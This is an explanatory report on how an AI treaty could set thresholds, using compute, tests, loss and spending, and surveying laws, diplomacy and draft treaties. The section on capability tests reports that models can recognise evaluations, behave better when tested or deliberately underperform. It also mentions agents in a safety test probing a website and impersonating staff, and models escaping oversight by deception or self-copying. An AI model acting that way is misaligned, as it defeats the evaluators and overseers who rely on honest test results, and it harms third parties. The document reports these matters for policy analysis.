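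Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. Recent models work through a problem at length before replying, and usually do better with more time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of ability, and o3 scored 149. A training threshold could include the reinforcement learning that produced much of this gain, but not the computing used for longer reasoning.

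Developers can also get round the limit by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers so that it picks up much of the large one's ability. If the large model took 10^27 operations and the small one 10^24, the small one used a hundredth of a 10^26 threshold. A treaty could add the large model's operations to the small one's total, but a rival that distils through paid access to the large model wouldn't know that figure. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. At that pace, an amendment that takes 20 months would arrive after home computers could run models as capable as the frontier models that existed when it was proposed.

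### A line at 10^26

If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations can do what took 10^26 at the start. After four years, 1.2 × 10^24 is enough. A threshold left at 10^26 would be nine times too high after two years and 81 times too high after four.

The largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the largest run at signature used 10^26 operations, the largest two years later would use about 2.5 × 10^27. An unchanged threshold would then cover runs 25 times smaller than the largest, while missing models that had the ability it was meant to catch but were trained with less compute. The treaty would have to raise its threshold every year to keep covering only the few most advanced developers, but lower it to keep covering a dangerous ability.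 Unless drafters have decided which they want, someone will object to any revision.

### How fast are costs falling?

The factor of three comes from research on the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. Applying that rate to training is an assumption, but earlier estimates for pretraining were similar.

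Prices have fallen faster more recently. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in September, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a different model could do it for four hundredths of a cent. Cheaper chips, competition and some companies selling at a loss also lower prices, so 13-fold is too high an estimate of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given score.

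Roodman and Bye also found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies can charge a premium for a new ability at first, which explains part of the early drop. If training needs follow a similar curve, a threshold set at the newest level of ability will go out of date fastest while governments are still ratifying the treaty.

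There is also evidence that progress in pretraining has sped up. Researchers measure this progress by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

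Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a speedup of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. Epoch AI's and METR's indexes of ability show no matching break, and the fall in Anthropic's loss has sped up less clearly than the fall in OpenAI's. The LessWrong commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the jump may not repeat. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so these figures don't directly measure any reduction in the compute needed.

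METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic gives a more useful estimate for thresholds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put the company's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If savings from better algorithms also came twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth, and the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year. This is a rough inference from one company, but probably the best current guess for the leading developers. The table shows how many operations would match the ability that 10^26 operations gave at the start. The 20-month column corresponds to the time it took to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules.

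| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 20 months | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (small-scale test, 2019–2025) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold (estimate up to 2025) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold (best guess for late 2026) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^22 |

At the ninefold rate, a threshold that was right when a state proposed it would be 39 times too high by the time the amendment took effect, compared with six times at the threefold rate. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, it would be 11 to 240 times too high.

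The four-year figure in the bottom row is about a twentieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and it is not a safe basis for planning. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For example, a hypothetical technique might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Savings measured on the largest runs may therefore not carry over to small ones, so the smallest numbers in the table are probably too low.

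A treaty body could measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. METR (2026) studied a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight chips as fast as they can. Because the hardware and target never change, the record time tracks the compute needed. By April 2026, AI agents had contributed four of the recent improvements. But the model is tiny and entrants can borrow published ideas, so the contest is only a rough guide to what happens inside a large company.

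### From a test to a line

A capability threshold starts from a harm, such as a model helping an amateur break into a power grid's computers. Evaluators write tasks that resemble steps towards the harm and have people of known skill try them for comparison. They choose the score at which a model would add serious danger, and reaching that score triggers a duty, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

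A model's score depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try. Suppose the threshold is 25 out of 50 hacking tasks, and a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on one try. With one try per task, it will solve about 15 and stay below the threshold. If the evaluators allow five tries and count any success, its chance on each task rises to 83%, and it will solve about 42. Real attempts at a task tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller, but it could easily be enough to cross the threshold. Better tools and extra training also raise scores. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and a government that hosts the developer has a reason to prefer less of it, since a lower score can keep the model below the threshold.

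The conditions of a test can affect the trend it shows. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Progress on the fourth, a test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up, and Epoch AI thinks those restrictions may be the reason.

Test scores can also make a model look more useful than it is. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, about half of the AI-written code that passed one well-known programming test would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

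Thresholds based on test scores also go out of date because the tests become too easy. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Tests meant to last for years now last for months. Once every new model scores 95%, evaluators can't tell whether a model is slightly or far past the threshold. They need a harder test, and the parties then have to agree on a new threshold.

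Harder tests are expensive. METR rates a task by how long it takes a person. In March 2025, it found that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and the doubling time has since fallen to about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Timing several experts on a task that takes a month would mean paying each of them for a month.

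A model may also notice that it is being tested. In November 2026 three METR researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave better in it than it would in ordinary use, and one that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly.

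A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. The model may be unable to do the task, but it may also be deliberately underperforming, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Noise limits on fireworks don't have this problem, because a firework is as loud in the laboratory as in the street.

### The case of automated AI research

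Governments have a strong reason to set a threshold at AI that does AI research, because a company whose models improve their successors could outpace any treaty body. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that developers must avoid models improving themselves without human oversight. But published measures of how close companies are to that threshold give conflicting results, mostly because they measure different things.

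Anthropic reported that by July 2026 contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, but that doesn't make research eight times faster. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster while everything else stayed the same, the researcher would work about 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, using standard economic assumptions, argues that the gain for individual researchers was more than twofold.

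In a blog post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic was due to AI, which implies that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Models did much worse in METR's tests of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

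Suppose a treaty set its threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of research. Anthropic would have exceeded it by a factor of four judged by the volume of code alone, but would be just short of it on METR's estimate and far short on the evaluation-design task. OpenAI's success rate could not be compared with the threshold.

Outside evaluators can't easily settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually good access to the company, but to avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published version. An international inspector would face the same objection, and governments that had not seen the evidence would have to take the inspector's word. METR (2026) also pointed out in July that progress in finished models is a late signal,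 because it appears only once a developer has built the faster-improving model.

### Other triggers

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to use pretraining loss (or, equivalently, perplexity) as a shared measure. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for better algorithms and data. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says has brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. It could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

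Companies' loss figures are hard to compare, because each prepares text differently and trains on different data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers the measure useful, at least for comparing models from the same developer. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly on it, although they came almost three years apart.

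A treaty could instead set its threshold by how much a developer spends, which would count all of a company's work, including reinforcement learning and distillation. But spending changes quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have excluded the company in 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at about forty times that rate. The same threshold would in time cover many firms far from the frontier.

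Effects in the world, such as accidents or a jump in the number of software flaws discovered, don't depend on any estimate of what a model can do. But they come late, and somebody has to notice and report them. In October 2026 AI agents in another organisation's safety test probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published a report, but many victims of such an attack would prefer not to.

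| Trigger | What a treaty body would have to measure | How it fails over time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, running time and the stages that count | Equal ability needs fewer operations, and ordinary runs pass the line |
| Pretraining loss | Each base model's predictions on the same secret text | Reinforcement learning adds ability without changing the loss |
| Capability test | Scores under agreed tools, attempts and budgets | Models reach top scores or recognise the test |
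| Developer spending | Audited accounts, including those of state laboratories | Spending at the leading companies at least triples each year |
| Effects in the world | Reports from victims and developers | It dates slowly but responds only after the event |

Drafters can also combine triggers, much as the chemical weapons ban uses lists to decide what to inspect and a broader test to decide what is illegal. Training compute or spending would determine which developers must report, and evaluators would then test their models. The treaty could cover developers that exceed either threshold or only those that exceed both. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year and distils a model with 10^24 operations. If the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $1 billion, the company must report under the first rule but not the second. A start-up that spends $20 million distilling somebody else's model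 would be exempt under both rules, and the treaty body would learn what the model could do only by testing it.

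## What have governments settled so far about AI thresholds?

The European Union and California have each written a training compute threshold into law, but no treaty contains one. Both laws leave capability thresholds largely to the companies that build the models, and in 2026 diplomats mostly created forums to discuss them.

### Two laws with a number in them

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk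 because of its abilities or number of users. This could include a model that a start-up distils from a stronger one using only 10^24 operations.

The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. No national parliament has to ratify the change. The ozone treaty's adjustment rule works in much the same way, but the EU already had a legislature and courts when it gave the Commission this power.

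The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms would justify a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware a higher one. If the Commission had lowered the threshold since August 2024 to match a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, it would now be about 8 × 10^23. If the Commission had raised it to match the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, it would be about 4 × 10^26, roughly 500 times higher.

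California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. Only the legislature can change these figures, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

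Neither number appears to have changed so far. The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, but the main effect was to postpone the duties on "high-risk" uses by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Some critics worry more about checking the number than about revising it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results itself.

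The United States adopted a federal compute threshold and then dropped it. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished. Trump's order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but Tanner and colleagues note that the order rules out compulsory licensing. Secrecy makes some sense if the decision draws on intelligence about cyberattacks, but it would be hard to copy in a treaty because other governments couldn't tell which models were covered.

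Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would give the job to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026).

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would presumably judge case by case which models were too dangerous to allow.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which would let the regulator draw the line each time it said yes or no.
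- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government set limits on how fast capabilities grow, as well as block particular models.

### The promise made in Seoul

Governments once planned to agree on capability thresholds together. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 states and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It set out their plan to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could cause such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

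The ministers described two kinds of dangerous model. One could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They didn't specify how much help would be too much, or which test would measure it. Their suggested criteria also included a developer's safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. These factors are sensible for judging risk, but they would make a poor treaty threshold because the same model could exceed it at one company and not at another.

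The Paris summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain, which had both signed in Seoul, refused to sign it. The New Delhi summit a year later did not produce thresholds either.

Companies have done more than ministers to set thresholds. The day before the ministerial statement, 16 AI companies promised in Seoul to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit, and many did. Both laws build on this practice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to define their own risk tiers. Governments can at least compare these documents, but a company can rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient, whereas a chemical manufacturer can't take its product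 off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

### What the Council of Europe traded for agreement

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The drafters took this definition almost word for word from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Companies at the talks had asked for a definition in line with the OECD's, to avoid conflicting rules.

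The definition is broad enough to cover both a spam filter and a frontier model, so it should last a long time. But it does not help governments decide which systems are dangerous, and the treaty sets no capability threshold. It instead requires governments to apply their existing duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, with measures proportionate to the risk.

The treaty has a conference of the parties, which can discuss how to interpret the text and consider amendments. The parties will write the conference's rules of procedure after the treaty takes effect, so the first states to ratify will largely decide how much it does. The climate convention's parties also left their rules for later, and they still have no voting rule.

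The treaty needed five ratifications to take effect and had not yet received them in November 2025. That month the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, published a study of the negotiations, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). It drew on interviews with people involved and found that the main participants repeatedly gave up content to reach agreement.

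The governments negotiating the treaty first gave up precision. The European Commission and many EU governments wanted a text that many countries would join, and they could accept loose wording because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Campaign groups wanted explicit bans on some uses of AI and warned that the treaty could end up as a declaration of principles.

The most bitter argument was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The EU wanted to cover them by default and let states opt out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. The American side won, so each state chooses how to deal with other companies and must explain its choice when it ratifies.

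The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with bad human rights records couldn't join while exempting their security services. EU governments considered it their own responsibility and would not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it, so the treaty leaves it out.

The concessions on companies were largely meant to get the United States to sign, which it did in September 2024. Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under Trump. If it doesn't, the other parties will be left with an exemption they accepted largely for a country that isn't a member. The exemption still had some value, because Canada, Japan and Britain had also wanted it and have signed. Similarly, American negotiators helped shape the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified.

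The talks also show how far domestic law limits what negotiators can define. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate that fitted the AI Act, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. American negotiators had no AI statute to rely on and would promise little beyond what the president could already order agencies to do. Negotiators of a compute threshold today would have to reconcile the EU's 10^25, California's 10^26 and a classified American list.

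### The diplomacy of 2026

Since then, governments have created several forums on AI, none with the power to set a threshold. The table lists what governments settled at each step and what they put off.

| Step in 2026 | Fixed | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Two bodies, without power to make rules | Any rule or threshold |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | An agreement to create an organisation, signed by 29 countries | Any threshold for dangerous models |
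| September call on frontier AI | Three tasks for a possible institution | The thresholds, and whether to create the institution |
| US–China talks | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Guterres's November call | A deadline of one year | Nearly everything else |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva in July. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The UN's climate scientists have taken the same approach to "dangerous" warming. This approach protects the panel's reputation, but governments that want a threshold will have to choose it themselves.

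They could do so at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time that week with all 193 UN members invited. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This matters for thresholds because most states have no frontier developer to regulate and will probably want something in return for supporting limits, much as China and India wanted money before they would join the ozone treaty. According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

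The leaders' call of September 2026 came closest to asking for thresholds, because its proposed institution would act when models crossed them. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Only nine of those countries had promised in Seoul to identify thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most leading developers are therefore in countries that did not sign.

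The call also asked governments only to "explore" an institution. Ministers in Seoul had been more ambitious about thresholds and had set themselves a date, but their statement did not mention any international body that could act on a threshold once states had agreed on it.

### An IAEA, an FAA or a FINRA

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" predate all of these steps. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing, but they did not specify the threshold. A UN advisory body considered an agency in 2024 but did not recommend one yet, preferring the panel and the dialogue.

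In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading American AI companies each published a plan for governing AI, which The Next Web compares in *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the IAEA, which would use access to models and markets to get countries to join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies American aircraft, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the government oversees. He would begin with voluntary reviews.

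All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release and the United States to lead. Critics replied that large companies can afford a heavy certification process but smaller rivals can't. If that is right, the companies have a stake in who sets the threshold and how much it costs to prove that a model is below it.

On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Bengio spoke at the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), they started from different places:

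- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one, along with agreements to promote technology that is safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, as well as fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents.
- Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.

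Amodei's ban would be the easiest to define because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. A ban on states would therefore add little unless it also put duties on developers, such as testing whether their models can help make these weapons. Those duties would need a threshold for what counts as help. Altman's standards would deal first with the harder problem of measurement, since governments can't agree on a threshold before they agree on how to measure.

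That September, AI Safety Connect, a group that brings together diplomats and AI safety researchers, called on governments to negotiate thresholds and an authority to verify them in the same talks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched a year earlier, had urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not begun such talks.

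### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Washington meeting produced the main result on AI, which was a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

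The two governments even used different names for the subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But when China's state news agency announced the channel in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), it used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean all AI. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any person. If the term is read that way, a channel for "super intelligence incidents" might never carry a message about an ordinary model.

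Neither the U.S. nor China has published what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough to require notice or what notice each side would give. Just over seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

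There are good precedents for starting this way. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline "for use in time of emergency" and left each side to decide what an emergency was. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that could be of "radiological safety significance" to another country, without setting a numerical threshold for significance.

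Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and the company shuts it down within an hour. If the two countries have only a hotline, American officials may call Beijing if they think it wise. A duty to notify would require them to know whether a breach of one hospital lasting less than an hour must be reported, and China would want the right to complain if they judged wrongly. A hotline can therefore open without a definition of a reportable incident, but neither side can then easily accuse the other of failing to use it.

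The Shenzhen meeting added a statement about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a person. These rules are quite different, because the ship's gun from the talks on autonomous weapons, which shoots down missiles by itself, would break the first but probably not the second. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons was narrower and much clearer.

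### What each side wants

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. American officials believe that their country's lead in AI itself makes people safer. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he says people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, a treaty that slowed American companies would leave everyone more exposed, particularly if other countries cheated.

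The United States controls its own frontier models to some extent. Five leading developers have agreed to let the government test their models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in the summer of 2026 Washington twice restricted or delayed a release over fears of cyberattacks. The United States objects mainly to giving other states a say. It has three-quarters of the computing power of the largest machines, and so has a lot to lose in a body where each state has one vote.

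In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In July he had asked for shared rules and technical standards. China also wants its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to share innovation more widely, which appeals to countries that feel left out of the American-led groupings. This approach puts institutions first. Because Chinese companies are behind and short of advanced chips, China can favour cooperation in general while losing little from the delay in agreeing on anything specific.

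China's public position is more favorable to a treaty than the American one, but hardly more precise. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't describe any agreed safety mechanism, and China, like the United States, did not join the September call. In the talks on autonomous weapons, China supported a ban but proposed a definition that would have covered few weapons anyone wanted. Other governments therefore have reason to ask which models it would count as dangerous.

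There are signs that the United States and China might agree on something narrower. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said the dialogue will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. If the two governments compared their tests, they would be working on the measurement that any later threshold needs, without having to call it a treaty.

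### A year to agree

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called for a framework within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's call to action was mostly about investment in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips.

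A year would be fast. Governments took about fifteen months to negotiate the climate convention, which set no numerical limit and drew on the work of an existing scientific panel. Guterres also won't be in office to hold them to the date, because his term ends on 31 December 2026.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a pact in November, hoping that Trump's midterm losses would make Washington more willing. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the rules for banks without a treaty and can't force any country to adopt them. A similar body could start quickly and recommend a threshold, and each government would then decide whether to put it into law.

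## What do proposed AI treaties fix at signature, and what do they leave to a new body?

Governments have not written a treaty that limits frontier AI, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. The most detailed drafts set a limit on training compute in the treaty text and differ mainly over who may change it. One would let a single official lower the limit overnight, while another would leave changes to a yearly meeting that has no voting rule.

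### Five drafts

The strictest proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft would ban superintelligence and create an agency to enforce the ban at the same time. In their annotations, the drafters call their numbers guesses and add that a real treaty might leave them out, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT) left the details of inspection to later agreements. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a similar proposal, built around a coalition led by the United States and China.

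*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes two thresholds. States would ban models above the higher one, regulate those between the two, and negotiate about an agency later.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, favours the method that Villalobos and Maas examined. It proposes a convention with an objective and a conference of the parties, and lists nine protocols that could follow.

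*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. Government safety institutes would test every model above a compute threshold, and states would have to stop the development of any model that the institutes found to pose an unacceptable risk.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that states have agreed on a compute cap and discusses how they should loosen it.

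| Draft | Terms it settles | Limits at signature | Body | Who moves the limits | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | AI, superintelligence, training run, chip cluster | Ban above 10^24 operations; report from 10^22 | Full agency at once | Director-General for 30 days, then a council majority | 12 months' notice, giving up large chip clusters |
| Miotti | AI (six ways), human-level AI, superintelligence | Ban above 10^24; regulate above 10^21 | Agency, after more negotiation | Yearly meeting with no voting rule; later the agency | Six months' notice |
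| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Four tiers of risk | No numbers | Conference of the parties; other bodies by protocol | Later protocols | Left to the closing clauses |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Who tests, and what follows | A compute threshold, number left open | Existing safety institutes | The institutes, with no voting rule | Not covered |
| Finke | A compute cap | Number left open | New organisation to propose conditions for loosening the cap | The parties, by agreement | Four months' notice; the cap ends after five years unless renewed |

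### The same number, counted differently

*Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's proposed treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the parties would presume that any developer exceeding the treaty's compute limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The chemical weapons ban also pairs a broad definition with precise lists, but its definition still applies to chemicals that are not listed. The AI treaty's presumption applies only above the compute limits, so below them an accuser would have to show what the developer was trying to build.

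Miotti's draft bans human-level AI regardless of compute, and describes such AI as matching people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". In 2023 few people thought any model met that description, but governments could now argue for months over whether the best models do.

Both drafts ban models above 10^24 operations, but *If Anyone Builds It* counts 16-bit operations and Miotti counts 32-bit ones, which use longer numbers and run more slowly. A developer who did 1.5 × 10^24 operations in the 16-bit format would break the limit in the first draft. Under Miotti's, the same run might count as 7.5 × 10^23 and be legal if the parties decided that two 16-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation. Miotti's draft has no rule for converting them.

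Both drafts would ban training runs as large as the one that produced GPT-4. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is twenty times the training limit in both drafts. *If Anyone Builds It* would stop only new training, so people could go on using GPT-4. Miotti would also ban the possession and use of models above the threshold. Miotti would require safeguards even for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent story and took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train.

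Nobody has a way to work out the right compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found suggested thresholds for regulating models that ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals added a second or third threshold. One by Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10^23 for an international laboratory and ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25.

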